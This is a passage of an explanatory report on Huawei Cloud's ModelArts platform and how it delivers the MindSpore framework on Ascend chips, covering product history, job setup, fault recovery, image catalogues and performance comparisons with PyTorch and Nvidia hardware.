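# Huawei Cloud ModelArts and its role in delivering MindSpore

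## What is ModelArts, and how did it come to carry MindSpore?

ModelArts is Huawei Cloud's platform for building, training and running AI models. Huawei Cloud is the cloud computing business of the Chinese technology company Huawei, which announced ModelArts in October 2018 alongside the Ascend family of AI chips and an AI framework, MindSpore. Huawei presented all of them as parts of one system, but outside developers could not download MindSpore until March 2020. ModelArts has changed so much that the name now covers three rather different products.

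An AI framework is a software library for writing and training neural networks. The developer describes the network and supplies the data. The framework runs examples through the network, measures the error, calculates how much each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to it, and changes them all slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. MindSpore and PyTorch are both AI frameworks. PyTorch began at Meta, and developers of large language models use it widely.

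An AI chip does the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Huawei calls its Ascend chips neural processing units (NPUs). Before a framework can use a chip, someone has to write a routine for that chip for every basic operation. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN.

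A cloud AI platform rents out chips, stores data, supplies machines with the framework already installed, starts training jobs, keeps their logs, and makes the finished models available for other programs to call. A competent engineering team with its own servers could do all this itself, so customers pay mainly for convenience.

Owning every layer helps any maker of a new AI chip attract developers, who have years of code written for Nvidia's hardware and little reason to rewrite it. A chipmaker with its own framework can tune that framework to the chip without waiting for anyone else. If it also runs a cloud platform, it can install the chip and framework there in advance and let customers try them without buying a server.

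### The stack of October 2018

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the system on 10 October 2018 at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai. It had four layers (Huawei, 2018). The lowest was the Ascend chips. The second was CANN, a library of chip operators (basic mathematical steps, such as matrix multiplication) with a toolkit for writing more. The third was MindSpore, a "unified training and inference framework for device, edge, and cloud". Inference means running a model after training, and the edge means small computers close to where the data arises, such as beside a camera or a factory machine. The top layer, "application enablement", included ModelArts, programming interfaces and pre-integrated solutions. Huawei meant the new layers to support Huawei Cloud EI, its existing AI service for companies and governments, which dated from September 2017.

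Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018*, a market-research note, names the first two chips as the Ascend 910 and the Ascend 310. The 910 was a large chip for training models in data centres, and the 310 was a low-power chip for running finished models. Forrester placed them alongside Alibaba's Ali-NPU, Baidu's Kunlun and Google's TPU, so Huawei was one of several companies that wanted their own chips. Google already had the TPU, the TensorFlow framework and a cloud through which it rented out TPUs.

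The same note listed US regulatory barriers among Huawei's critical challenges. Those barriers rose sharply in May 2019, when the US government put Huawei on its export blacklist. In June 2026, Converge Digest's trade-press analysis *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure Stack* described the whole enterprise as a "domestic stack" that US export restrictions had forced China to build. That is a fair account of why the stack matters to Huawei now, but it fits the original plan less well. The plan came seven months before the blacklisting, and Huawei justified it at the time by the need for plentiful, affordable computing power.

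### ModelArts before MindSpore

Huawei marketed ModelArts as a way to speed up AI development. According to Comms Business' *Huawei Releases Faster Full-Lifecycle AI Development Platform*, the company estimated that labelling and preparing data took almost half of a project's time. To reduce this, ModelArts used iterative training, in which people label part of the data and a model learns from those labels, leaving fewer items to label by hand. It also offered automated learning, which later Huawei documentation describes as a zero-code tool that trains a model from examples the user supplies. Users could deploy a finished model to cloud servers, edge machines or devices with one click. Huawei's example was a traffic system whose updated model has to go out to several types of camera at once. Forrester also lists, among the launch features, a marketplace for AI assets and tuning of hyperparameters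 (the settings a developer fixes before training starts).

Huawei claimed that ModelArts made data labelling and preparation a hundred times more efficient and halved training times on the same hardware. Comms Business gives no baseline or test for either figure. Even if the first figure is accurate, it would shorten a whole project by just under half, because data work is only half of the total.

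Neither account of the launch specifies which frameworks or chips the first customers used, but the dates rule out most of Huawei's own. The Ascend 910 went on sale in August 2019, ten months after ModelArts appeared, and Huawei released MindSpore as open-source software in March 2020. Early customers must therefore have trained with other organisations' frameworks, and very probably on GPUs. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts 服务公告* (2025), a collection of service notices, describes a remnant of that period, a ModelArts function that converted models from TensorFlow and Caffe, an older framework from the University of California, Berkeley, into files that Ascend hardware could run. Such a function would be useful only if customers already had TensorFlow and Caffe models.

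### How MindSpore reached the platform

The MindSpore guide *Using MindSpore on the Cloud* introduces ModelArts as a place where developers can try the framework on Ascend chips. It first directs them to a sign-up page for the "beta testing program of the ModelArts Ascend Compute Service". They then create a training job and choose "Ascend-Powered-Engine" and a MindSpore version from a menu, with version 0.5 used in the worked example. The guide also mentions version 1.1, so developers apparently still needed to join the beta programme to use the chips after MindSpore's first full release.

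At that stage, MindSpore had no functions for reading from Huawei Cloud's object storage, where ModelArts kept customers' data. Scripts had to call MoXing, a separate Huawei Cloud library, to copy the data in before training and the results out afterwards. A MindSpore program that ran on a developer's own Ascend machine therefore needed small changes to run on ModelArts.

Huawei also rebuilt the underlying training service. Huawei Cloud's *What's New* (2026) dates the new version to May 2021. Huawei shut down the old version in June 2023; according to the service notices, it could no longer meet developers' needs. From May 2022 the new service could restart a job automatically after a hardware fault, which matters much more for a month-long run on hundreds of chips than for the small image models of 2018.

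By early 2025 MindSpore had become a routine component of ModelArts. Huawei Cloud recommended MindSpore 2.3.0 for ModelArts release 6.7.0 in a compatibility table in its February notices, and MindSpore 2.4.0 for release 6.8.0 in the March edition, *ModelArts 服务公告* (2025). Both tables also included a recommended version of PyTorch, and Huawei Cloud supplied each framework in its own preset image, a ready-made software environment.

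### Lite, Standard and Studio

In November 2024 Huawei Cloud reorganised the ModelArts manuals by product, and the new divisions are the clearest guide to what the name now covers.

ModelArts Standard is the direct successor to the 2018 platform and has its own manual, Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts 用户指南（Standard）* (2025). It offers the full development pipeline, with notebooks for writing code, managed training jobs, and services for deploying trained models. Customers choose a framework, and the platform manages the machines.

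ModelArts Lite gives customers much more direct access to the hardware. Lite Server, which some notices still call DevServer, provides individual machines, while Lite Cluster provides a group of them under Huawei's container-management service, which spreads software across many computers. Lite customers do more of the maintenance themselves. In August 2025, for instance, Huawei Cloud added a plug-in to Lite Server for upgrading Ascend software, running stress tests and diagnosing faults, and said it cut the time to locate a fault from three days to three hours.

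Huawei's largest hardware also appeared under Lite. In June 2025, Huawei Cloud announced CloudMatrix384 in the product history and put its instructions under Lite Server. The system links 384 Ascend processors so that they work as one unit. Huawei Cloud says additional switches can join these units into clusters of up to 160,000 processors.

ModelArts Studio, by contrast, hides the chips and the framework from its customers. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Studio（MaaS） 用户指南* (2025) identifies the product in its title as MaaS, or Model-as-a-Service, meaning that Huawei Cloud hosts a model and customers send it requests. They cannot choose MindSpore and have no reason to care about it. In January 2026 Huawei Cloud separated the MaaS documentation from that of ModelArts; its stated reason was to make the documentation richer and easier to search. By then the hosted-model business was plainly becoming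 too large to document as one part of ModelArts.

Many of the hosted models come from other companies. IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026) reports that on 1 November 2026 Huawei Cloud announced that MaaS would stop selling two of Huawei's own models, openPangu-2.0-Flash and openPangu-2.0-Pro, on 6 November and switch them off on 30 November. Huawei Cloud advised customers to move to a DeepSeek model and to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. New openPangu versions were being planned, with no date given.

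### What Huawei removed, and the version of June 2026

Automated learning, one of the attractions of the launch, did not last. Huawei Cloud introduced a new version in June 2023 and closed the old one in May 2024, when users lost the records of their earlier jobs. It planned to remove text classification in December 2024. The February 2025 notices then said that the entire function would close in every region on 23 May 2025, after which users could still view old jobs but not start new projects. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts 快速入门* (2024), the beginners' guide of October 2024, still explained how to classify household rubbish with automated learning, so either the decision came quickly or the manuals lagged behind it.

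In April 2024 Huawei Cloud withdrew its tool for converting TensorFlow and Caffe models, which produced files in the .om format. It explained that Huawei now expected Ascend chips to run models mainly in another format, .mindir, which MindSpore's own conversion tool produces. Huawei had also begun to offer conversion into .mindir from PyTorch and from ONNX, a neutral exchange format. Under that plan, MindSpore would help run models even for customers who had written none of their code in it.

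Other functions disappeared through merger. The separate data-labelling platform, for example, closed in January 2023, but its labelling console moved into ModelArts. The additions were geared towards large models. ModelArts added the ability to import them for inference in August 2023, and support for Ray in February 2026. Ray is software that coordinates many machines, and developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. ModelArts began by helping companies with little AI expertise build their own small models, but its newer functions mostly serve people who are adapting or running very large ones.

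Huawei presented the next generation, ModelArtsNext, on 5 June 2026 at its INSPIRE conference in Shanghai. Huawei (2026) names four core capabilities:

- Reinforcement learning as a service, where a customer can set up a training task in one minute.
- Confidential inference, which protects data and models while the chips are working on them.
- Model routing, which sends each request to whichever hosted model suits it best.
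- A "model matrix", apparently the catalogue of models on offer. Huawei counted more than 15 model services.

Huawei says that routing picks the right model over 95% of the time and lowers the cost of calls by 20% on average, but does not say how it defines the right model or what the 20% is measured against. The English text offers "experience-first", "efficiency-first" and balanced routing modes, while the Chinese launch text, in 紫牛新闻's *华为云发布Agentic AI系列新品 打造智能时代“硅基黑土地”* (2026), lists the clearer options of cost first and quality first.

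It is not entirely clear how new ModelArtsNext is, but it seems to be an upgrade of ModelArts with added functions, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) described it in *刚刚，华为云一次发布了十几款AI新品* (2026). The ModelArts product history, which Huawei Cloud last updated on 27 August 2026, has no entry for ModelArtsNext and continues to list improvements to the existing service, including a July tutorial on moving PyTorch code from GPUs to Ascend chips. Huawei's announcement of ModelArtsNext does not mention MindSpore.

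ModelArts very probably also has a Chinese name, 魔坊 (Mofang, roughly "magic workshop"). In July 2026, *赋能制造业数字化 贵州华为云AI平台成为全国示范标杆* (2026), from the provincial news site 多彩贵州网, reported that China's industry ministry had chosen a Huawei Cloud platform of that name as an exemplary use of AI. The report calls Mofang a 模型训推平台 ("model training and inference platform"), the exact phrase 紫牛新闻 uses for ModelArtsNext. Huawei Cloud has also given Chinese names to sister products, such as 智果 for AgentArts and 码道 for CodeArts, and the first syllable of Mofang sounds the same as the first syllable of the Chinese word for "model". Neither report equates the two names, so the match is an inference.

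## How does a customer run MindSpore on Ascend chips through ModelArts?

A customer supplies a Python script and some data, and chooses the chips. ModelArts puts the script into a ready-made software environment, starts a copy of the script on every chip and saves the results. The steps below apply to ModelArts Standard as Huawei Cloud documented it in May and June 2026.

### From storage to a running service

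The customer first uploads the code and data to Huawei Cloud's Object Storage Service (OBS), which keeps files in top-level folders called buckets. The bucket must be in the same region as ModelArts, with encryption off because ModelArts cannot read encrypted buckets.

The customer then fills in a form. Huawei Cloud's *Creating a Training Job* explains each setting. The main entries are a preset image, the code folder, the Python file to run (the boot file), and the input and output locations. When the job starts, ModelArts copies the code and data into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and libraries. In MindSpore's early days on the platform, the customer's script had to copy the data itself.

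The built-in copying is limited to 10 GB of input and 1 GB of output, with no output file larger than 128 MB. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so anyone training one has to save it another way. Customers usually attach a shared file system to the job instead, which ModelArts allows only in a dedicated pool.

A pool is the group of machines from which a job gets its chips. All customers share the public pool and pay for what they use, while a dedicated pool belongs to one customer. Huawei Cloud recommends dedicated pools and advertises them as queue-free, but a customer's own jobs can still queue behind one another, so the form has a priority setting.

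Only MindSpore preset images on Ascend have a setting for choosing between two modes. "High-performance mode" turns off some maintenance functions to gain speed, which makes faults harder to locate. "Fault diagnosis mode" collects extra information about faults.

A submitted job waits as "Pending" and ends as "Completed", "Failed" or "Abnormal". The job page shows the script's printed output and keeps it for 30 days. According to Huawei Cloud's *Viewing Training Job Logs*, Ascend jobs also produce detailed logs from CANN and the chips, and MindSpore writes a separate log. These go to the customer's OBS folder and do not appear on the job page. If a machine restarts unexpectedly, its chip logs are lost.

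The customer can deploy the finished model as a real-time service, which gives other programs a web address to send inputs to. ModelArts adds a test page and monitoring. For a large, fixed dataset, the customer can use a batch service, which stops automatically when it has processed everything.

### What an image name records

On 29 April 2026 Huawei Cloud created a preset image whose name consists of six fields joined by hyphens, beginning with mindspore_2.7.2-cann_8.5.2. Together the fields list the image's contents and the hardware it needs, and Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Preset Images* gives the key. In order, they are:

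| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| mindspore_2.7.2 | Version 2.7.2 of the MindSpore framework |
| cann_8.5.2 | Version 8.5.2 of CANN |
| py_3.11 | Version 3.11 of the Python language |
| hce_2.0.2512 | Version 2.0.2512 of Huawei Cloud EulerOS, the operating system |
| aarch64 | The machine's main processor uses the 64-bit Arm design |
| snt9b | The Ascend chip for which Huawei adapted the image |

Snt9b is Huawei Cloud's own label. It very probably means the Ascend 910B, since the name of a 2023 image for the same chip ends in "d910b".

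The name leaves out the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides CANN into a driver, a runtime that executes programs, and libraries of ready-made operations. An image can include the runtime and libraries but not the driver, which works inside the core of the operating system, and a container uses the core of the machine it runs on. Huawei Cloud therefore has to install a suitable driver on the machine itself. For some older images, it lists the driver version separately. For example, MindSpore 2.7.0rc1 goes with CANN 8.2.RC1 and the driver package Ascend HDK 25.2.0.

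These versions have to match because each layer calls functions in the layer below. MindSpore calls CANN to multiply two matrices, and CANN's runtime sends commands to the driver. If a new MindSpore release calls a function that the installed CANN lacks, the call fails. Huawei Cloud warns in its May 2025 guide, *Creating a Custom Training Image (MindSpore + Ascend)*, that mismatched versions make training fail.

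That guide also shows how much work a preset image saves. Its example uses older software, MindSpore 2.1.1 and CANN 6.3.RC2. The customer has to:

1. Find an Arm machine and install Docker, a program for building containers.
2. Download CANN, MindSpore and Python. ModelArts accepts only the commercial edition of CANN, which not every customer has permission to download.
3. Write a build file that installs all of these, along with a few dozen supporting packages, and then build the image.
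4. Upload the image to Huawei Cloud's registry, register it with ModelArts and test it in a notebook.
5. Supply five start-up scripts that prepare the chips to work together.

The setup is easy to get wrong because Huawei Cloud's instructions call for an Arm server but then tell customers renting one to select x86, a rival processor design.

### One script on many chips

Training on several chips usually means dividing the data among them. Each chip holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the examples. After each step, the chips average their corrections to the model so that the copies stay identical. A model too large for one chip must also be divided, but the customer starts the job the same way.

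ModelArts starts the job with the Ascend-Powered-Engine, which combines a framework, CANN and a launch method. Huawei Cloud's *Starting Training Using a Preset Image's Boot File* explains that the engine runs the boot file once for every chip, so a machine with eight chips has eight processes (running copies of the script), one per chip. Each process reads its place in the job from environment variables, which are named values that the platform sets beforehand. RANK_ID is the process's number within the job, and RANK_SIZE is the total number of chips. Huawei Cloud tells customers not to open a network port in the script, because all eight copies would try to open it.

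The processes also need to find each other. The customer chooses how with a variable called MA_RUN_METHOD:

- If the customer leaves it unset, ModelArts supplies a rank table, a file that lists every chip in the job.
- With "msrun", MindSpore's own launcher takes over. A scheduling process on one machine connects all the others, so they need no rank table. By default it gives up if they have not connected within 600 seconds. This method requires MindSpore 2.3.0 or later.
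- With "torchrun", ModelArts uses PyTorch's launcher, together with the torch_npu adapter that lets PyTorch run on Ascend chips.

MindSpore 2.7.2 no longer supports launching from a rank table, although that is still the platform's default. Anyone who picks the April 2026 image should therefore set MA_RUN_METHOD to msrun. For a job on four machines with eight chips each, ModelArts would then run roughly this command on the first machine:

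`msrun --worker_num=32 --local_worker_num=8 --node_rank=0 --master_addr=<address of first machine> train.py`

The other machines run the same command with a node_rank of 1, 2 or 3.

MindSpore's early cloud tutorial, now well out of date, shows what the processes then do. It trains ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training set has 50,000 images, according to MindSpore's *Parallel Distributed Training (Ascend)*. In each process, the script reads the number of chips and its own chip's number, divides the images into one part per chip and takes one part. With eight chips, each process handles 6,250 images per pass. Every process also downloads the entire dataset into its own folder, which is wasteful but harmless with so little data.

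MindSpore reports speeds of about 1,800 images a second on one chip and 12,000 on eight. At those speeds, the full 92 passes take roughly 43 minutes on one chip and six minutes on eight. Accuracy was about 95% on one chip and 92% on eight. A likely reason is that eight chips together process more images between corrections, so the model is corrected fewer times in the same number of passes. MindSpore later dropped this example from the guide and directed readers to an exercise on recognising handwritten digits.

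### The layers under ModelArts

A CloudMatrix384 unit contains 48 machines with eight Ascend chips each. Four further layers of Huawei Cloud software make them usable, and Zuo and colleagues describe what each one manages:

- MatrixResource allocates the physical machines, taking account of how they are wired together. The customer asks for a quantity of computing power and does not have to study the wiring.
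- MatrixLink configures the networks within and between units, including the routes that data takes, so customers have no switches to set up.
- MatrixCompute prepares machines for use, joins several of them into one logical machine, adds or removes capacity, and deals with faults. It hides the boundaries between the physical machines.
- MatrixContainer decides where each container runs. Huawei built it on Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for running containers on many machines, so customers can keep working in a familiar way.

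ModelArts sits on top of these four layers, but customers still have to account for some of the hardware. Within a unit, bandwidth between two machines is almost the same as inside one machine; Zuo and colleagues report a loss of under 3%. Traffic between units uses a different network. For jobs that exchange a lot of data, Huawei Cloud therefore lets customers specify how many of a job's containers must share a unit. The total number of containers must be a multiple of that number, or ModelArts will not create the job. To choose the number well, the customer has to know which parts of the model communicate most.

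### Hangs and failures

The processes in a distributed job regularly wait for each other, so one stuck process can stop all of them. Huawei Cloud's *Detecting Training Job Suspension* includes a 2022 log of a job in which unevenly divided data left five of eight processes one pass ahead of the other three. Those three got no response from the others, and the job hung while still occupying its chips.

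ModelArts checks for hangs automatically. On each machine, it checks whether processes are still reading or writing data and, if not, whether chip usage is changing. After 30 minutes without activity, it reports a suspected hang. A separate check covers the whole job and applies when chip usage is flat on every machine and the CPUs are almost idle. Customers can change the 30-minute limit with the variable MA_HANG_DETECT_TIME. A shorter limit wastes less computing time (half an hour on 32 chips is 16 chip-hours) but would probably cause more false alarms, for example when a script pauses on purpose.

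When a training job hangs, ModelArts only reports it by default. Automatic restart is also off by default, so a fault ends the job unless the customer has enabled recovery. Huawei Cloud's *Training Job Rescheduling* distinguishes three levels of recovery, and the company's *Recovering a Training Job* divides these into five policies.

In process-level recovery, ModelArts stops the script's processes, keeps the containers and reruns the script. It does this after a hang, or after a chip fault that a reset can fix, such as certain memory errors. This kind of recovery needs no spare machine.

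Pod-level recovery deals with a broken machine. A pod is the container, or small group of containers, that Kubernetes places on a machine as one unit. ModelArts isolates the faulty machine and recreates only the affected pod on a healthy spare. The other pods stay in place, but their processes also stop and restart when the replacement is ready. Huawei Cloud's *Training Container Lifecycle* shows this with a job of three pods.

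At the job level, ModelArts isolates any machine it has found to be faulty, then deletes every pod and rebuilds the whole job. It also does this when a smaller repair fails. For instance, if a chip reset does not work, ModelArts isolates the machine and rebuilds the job elsewhere. If a job fails again after three consecutive rebuilds, with no sign of a hardware fault, ModelArts attributes the failure to the customer's code and stops rebuilding the job.

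All of these policies depend on checkpoints, the copies of the model's parameters that a script saves at intervals. After a fault, training resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce this repetition, but saving them takes time away from training, according to Huawei's *Recovery Time (MindSpore)*. The customer has to write the script so that it can resume, because ModelArts cannot do this for them.

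Since version 2.4, MindSpore has included a watchdog, on by default, that quickly ends the training process when it detects a fault. This helps because ModelArts rebuilds a failed job only if the script exits with an error code, so a process that keeps running after an error can block the recovery.

### What a customer can take elsewhere

A MindSpore script is fairly easy to move to another Ascend machine because the framework is open source and the code that defines the neural network does not depend on ModelArts. The customer has to replace the storage addresses, any calls to Huawei Cloud's MoXing library and some of the environment variables. With older versions, users running MindSpore on their own machines also had to write a file describing the chip network. MindSpore's developers told Huawei Cloud users to skip this step. With msrun, users on their own machines no longer need the file.

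Custom images are ordinary Docker images, and Huawei's *Creating a Container Image Using a Dockerfile (MindSpore)* describes a similar way of building them for other Ascend systems. A customer who moves an image to another Ascend machine still has to match it to that machine's driver. The image won't work on Nvidia hardware at all, because it relies on CANN, which works only with Ascend chips.

To run MindSpore on GPUs, a customer needs a different image that contains CUDA and a GPU version of the framework. Huawei Cloud's *Example*, a guide last updated in August 2024, shows how to build one, but with MindSpore 1.8.1, which was already old by then. ModelArts still listed a MindSpore-GPU launch option in May 2026, although Huawei Cloud says its preset MindSpore images are for Ascend. A customer who wants to be able to move to Nvidia would be safer writing in PyTorch.

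The recovery methods depend more on Ascend than on ModelArts. Huawei's *Fault Handling Description*, part of its documentation for Ascend systems, also covers recovery at the job, pod and process levels. A customer who leaves Huawei Cloud but keeps using Ascend chips can therefore set up similar recovery, though with more work. The customer would also have to rebuild the job configurations, storage connections and deployed web services, which are specific to Huawei Cloud.

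## How much of what ModelArts delivers is MindSpore?

Nearly half of the standard ModelArts images for Ascend chips contain MindSpore. But Huawei Cloud's specialised images for large models and reinforcement learning all use PyTorch, and so does the system behind its hosted models.

Customers who move from Nvidia to Ascend no longer depend on foreign chips, but they still depend on a framework that began abroad unless they also move from PyTorch to MindSpore. ModelArts lets customers change chips and keep their framework, and most of the recent evidence is about people doing that.

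### What the image catalogue contains

Huawei Cloud's June 2026 catalogue lists 27 core images: 14 for PyTorch, 12 for MindSpore and one for TensorFlow. The TensorFlow image dates from 2022 and runs on GPUs. The other 26 are for Ascend, and 46% of those are for MindSpore.

PyTorch's small lead comes partly from images for an old version. Huawei Cloud created most of the images in two batches. On 4 February 2026 it paired each of six CANN versions with both frameworks, then added two images for PyTorch 1.11, which came out in 2022. On 29 April it created three images for each framework. The few images from 2023 and 2025 have different dates for the two frameworks, but in 2026 Huawei Cloud has updated MindSpore on the same days as PyTorch, so it is clearly still maintaining MindSpore.

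The 12 MindSpore images cover nine versions of the framework, while the 14 PyTorch images cover only four. Frequent releases therefore account for part of MindSpore's image count.

The four specialised images look very different:

- VeOmni, from ByteDance's Seed team, trains models that handle images and speech as well as text.
- MindSpeed-LLM is a suite for training and adapting large language models on Ascend.
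- VeRL and AReaL are both for reinforcement learning.

All four contain PyTorch 2.7.1. MindSpeed builds on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's PyTorch library for training large models, and is not part of MindSpore despite the similar name. Someone who uses ModelArts to train a large language model and wants as much as possible prepared in advance will end up using PyTorch.

The catalogue shows which software Huawei Cloud thinks is worth preparing, but only a count of jobs by framework would show what customers run. Customers might start thousands of jobs from one image and none from another, and some build their own images. The selection also varies by region.

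### The framework behind the hosted models

Customers of Huawei Cloud's Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) don't deal with a framework, so Huawei Cloud could replace the one it uses without customers having to change their code. The choice of framework reflects the judgement of Huawei's own engineers, who know MindSpore well and have good reason to favour it.

They use PyTorch. Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025), in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, describes the system that serves DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and other models to MaaS customers. A language model answers in two stages. In prefill it reads the whole prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The team treats the two stages differently:

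- For prefill, it uses PyTorch's default mode, which sends operations to the chip one by one. This copes well with prompts of different lengths. The chip may sit idle between operations, but prefill operations are large enough for the delay to matter little.
- For decode, it uses TorchAir, a Huawei add-on for PyTorch. TorchAir compiles the model's operations into one graph beforehand and sends the whole graph to the chip at once, which removes the delay between operations.

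Compiling a whole graph in advance is one of MindSpore's selling points, so TorchAir gives PyTorch users part of what MindSpore offers. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei Cloud's April 2024 statement that it expected Ascend chips to run models mainly in MindSpore's .mindir format.

The team reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second for each Ascend 910C chip, in a test that ran a DeepSeek model on 144 chips. Each chip has two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and each die handled 60 requests at a time, or 120 per chip. One decode step took about 95 milliseconds. The model also predicted one token ahead and was correct about 90% of the time, so a step produced an average of 1.9 tokens per request, or one every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, 120 requests produce 2,400 tokens per second.

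The test was simpler than real traffic, because every prompt and answer was about 2,000 tokens long and all the requests finished prefill before any began decoding. The team presents 2,400 as a production speed in its conclusion, but reports only waiting times for production. On 128 chips, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens, the first token took 900 milliseconds and each later one took 34.8. Faster replies usually mean fewer requests per chip, so production throughput was probably well below the peak.

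### CloudMatrix384 against Nvidia

Zuo and colleagues tested a different serving system on CloudMatrix384, using machines that Huawei Cloud supplied through ModelArts Lite. They ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the unit's 384 chips, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. To save memory and time, they stored the model's parameters as 8-bit integers. Accuracy on 16 benchmarks stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

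They compared their speeds with published figures for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H800. All the numbers are tokens per second per chip:

| System | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend, on CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, with the SGLang serving software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

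An Ascend chip was thus about 10% slower than an H100 in both stages, though the decode tests used different batch sizes. The Ascend chips handled batches of 96 requests at 49.4 milliseconds per token, while the H100 handled batches of 128 at 55.6 milliseconds.

The paper's headline prefill figure is higher, at 6,688, but it is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across DeepSeek-R1's experts, the many small sub-networks that divide its work. In practice, some experts handle more than others.

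Zuo and colleagues put more weight on speed relative to each chip's theoretical computing power, where Ascend beats the H100 in both stages. This shows that the software uses the chip well. The measure is less useful to customers, who pay for chips and electricity rather than theoretical computing power.

In the same tests, cutting the time limit per token from 50 milliseconds to 15 for quicker replies reduced decode speed from 1,943 tokens a second to 538. Decoding was faster with shorter texts, reaching 2,733 tokens a second for prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. Text length and a more cautious assumption that 70% of guesses are correct probably explain much of the gap between 1,943 and the xDeepServe team's 2,400.

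These results are good evidence of independence from foreign chips, but they don't show whether MindSpore was used, because the description of the test setup mentions only CANN and an engine that Huawei optimised with the AI company SiliconFlow.

### Is MindSpore faster on Ascend?

Huawei develops MindSpore and Ascend together, so they should work well together, whereas PyTorch needs the torch_npu adapter to run on Ascend. Zuo and colleagues credit MindSpore with "native and highly optimized integration" but claim only "potentially superior performance". CANN's graph compiler, which merges operations and plans memory use, accepts graphs from PyTorch and TensorFlow as well as MindSpore.

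The most direct comparison of PyTorch and MindSpore is in *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Tsinghua University and Huawei moved AI-GOMS, an ocean-forecasting model, from PyTorch to MindSpore and trained both versions on 16 Ascend 910B chips. Total training time fell from 4.8 days to 4.4.

Most of that saving came from needing fewer passes through the data, 70 in MindSpore compared with 75 in PyTorch. Each pass took only 3% less time in MindSpore, 5,400 seconds compared with 5,580. The researchers stopped training once the error levelled off, which leaves some room for judgement, and every number of passes they report is a multiple of five. A second setup gave similar results, with a saving of 10% overall and 2% per pass.

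On Nvidia's A100, MindSpore was about 2% slower per pass than PyTorch. Each framework was slightly faster on the chip its developers know best, as you would expect from native integration. But the difference is small and could be noise, since there is only one figure per setup. MindSpore had a clearer lead when running the finished model, taking 11% less time per step than PyTorch on Ascend. It had the same lead on the A100, so integration with Ascend cannot be the reason.

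The move took a lot of work. Sun and colleagues had to redesign the model around a static graph, which fixes the sequence of calculations and the size of the inputs in advance. MindSpore also lacked some of PyTorch's operations, so they had to find substitutes, write their own or restructure the calculation. The new version predicted ocean currents and salinity about as well as the old one, but temperature slightly less well. I doubt many teams would do this for a 3% gain per pass.

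MindSpore has had a much larger lead in graph neural networks, which learn from connected data such as social networks. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) compares a new method with both frameworks' graph libraries on the same Ascend system. The method was 3.5 to 6.8 times faster than PyTorch's library and 1.4 to 2.4 times faster than MindSpore's. MindSpore's library was therefore at least 1.4 times as fast as PyTorch's (3.5 divided by 2.4).

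However, PyTorch with the new method was the fastest of the three. Both libraries had been using a slow workaround because the chip had no native version of a key operation, multiplying a mostly empty matrix by a full one. Once the researchers supplied it, PyTorch overtook MindSpore. A framework's speed on Ascend apparently depends heavily on which of its operations have been tuned for the chip.

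MindSpore's graph library also leaves much of the chip unused. *AcOrch* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library kept the matrix units of an Ascend 910B busy only 12% of the time on average. The library selects and collects data on the CPU while the Ascend chip waits. Splitting that work between the two made training 2.3 times faster and raised use of the matrix units to 53%. The researchers had MindSpore installed as the framework throughout, so the fault seems to lie in the graph library and not in MindSpore itself.

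### Models trained with MindSpore

The best-known early example is PanGu-Σ, a Huawei language model with just over a trillion parameters. In March 2023 Huawei's researchers reported that they had trained it with MindSpore on 512 Ascend 910 chips in about 100 days. The training run showed that MindSpore could handle very large networks, at least when Huawei itself used it. The paper's abstract mentions the chips and the framework but not ModelArts.

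In January 2026 an outside company, Zhipu, released an image generator called GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend hardware with MindSpore. This is better evidence of MindSpore's appeal than a Huawei model would be, but Zhipu made the release jointly with Huawei, so it was hardly an ordinary customer. Zhipu said it used Atlas 800T A2 servers, which companies can buy and run themselves, so the announcement does not establish that ModelArts was involved.

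PanGu-Σ and GLM-Image are examples of both kinds of self-sufficiency, but MindVL, despite its name, is probably an example of only one. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Huawei team trained this family of models, which interpret images and text, on Ascend chips. The team's training software combines parts of the MindSpeed libraries, whose core is based on Megatron-LM, so the underlying framework was very probably PyTorch. The paper's account of the training infrastructure does not mention ModelArts.

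The smaller MindVL model builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the larger one on DeepSeek-V3. Open models usually come with PyTorch code, which gives anyone adapting one a good reason to stay with PyTorch. The smaller MindVL averaged 86.5 across six benchmarks, against 86.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and used about a tenth as much training data.

Even a team at Huawei had to adjust PyTorch-style training for Ascend. It found that CANN 8.0 was inefficient at convolutions, a standard step in image processing, and replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications.

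### What PyTorch users run into

Most potential customers already have PyTorch code, and Huawei has worked hard to help them keep it. It supplies prebuilt torch_npu packages, compatibility guides and tools for converting CUDA code. ModelArts gained another migration tutorial in July 2026. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free".

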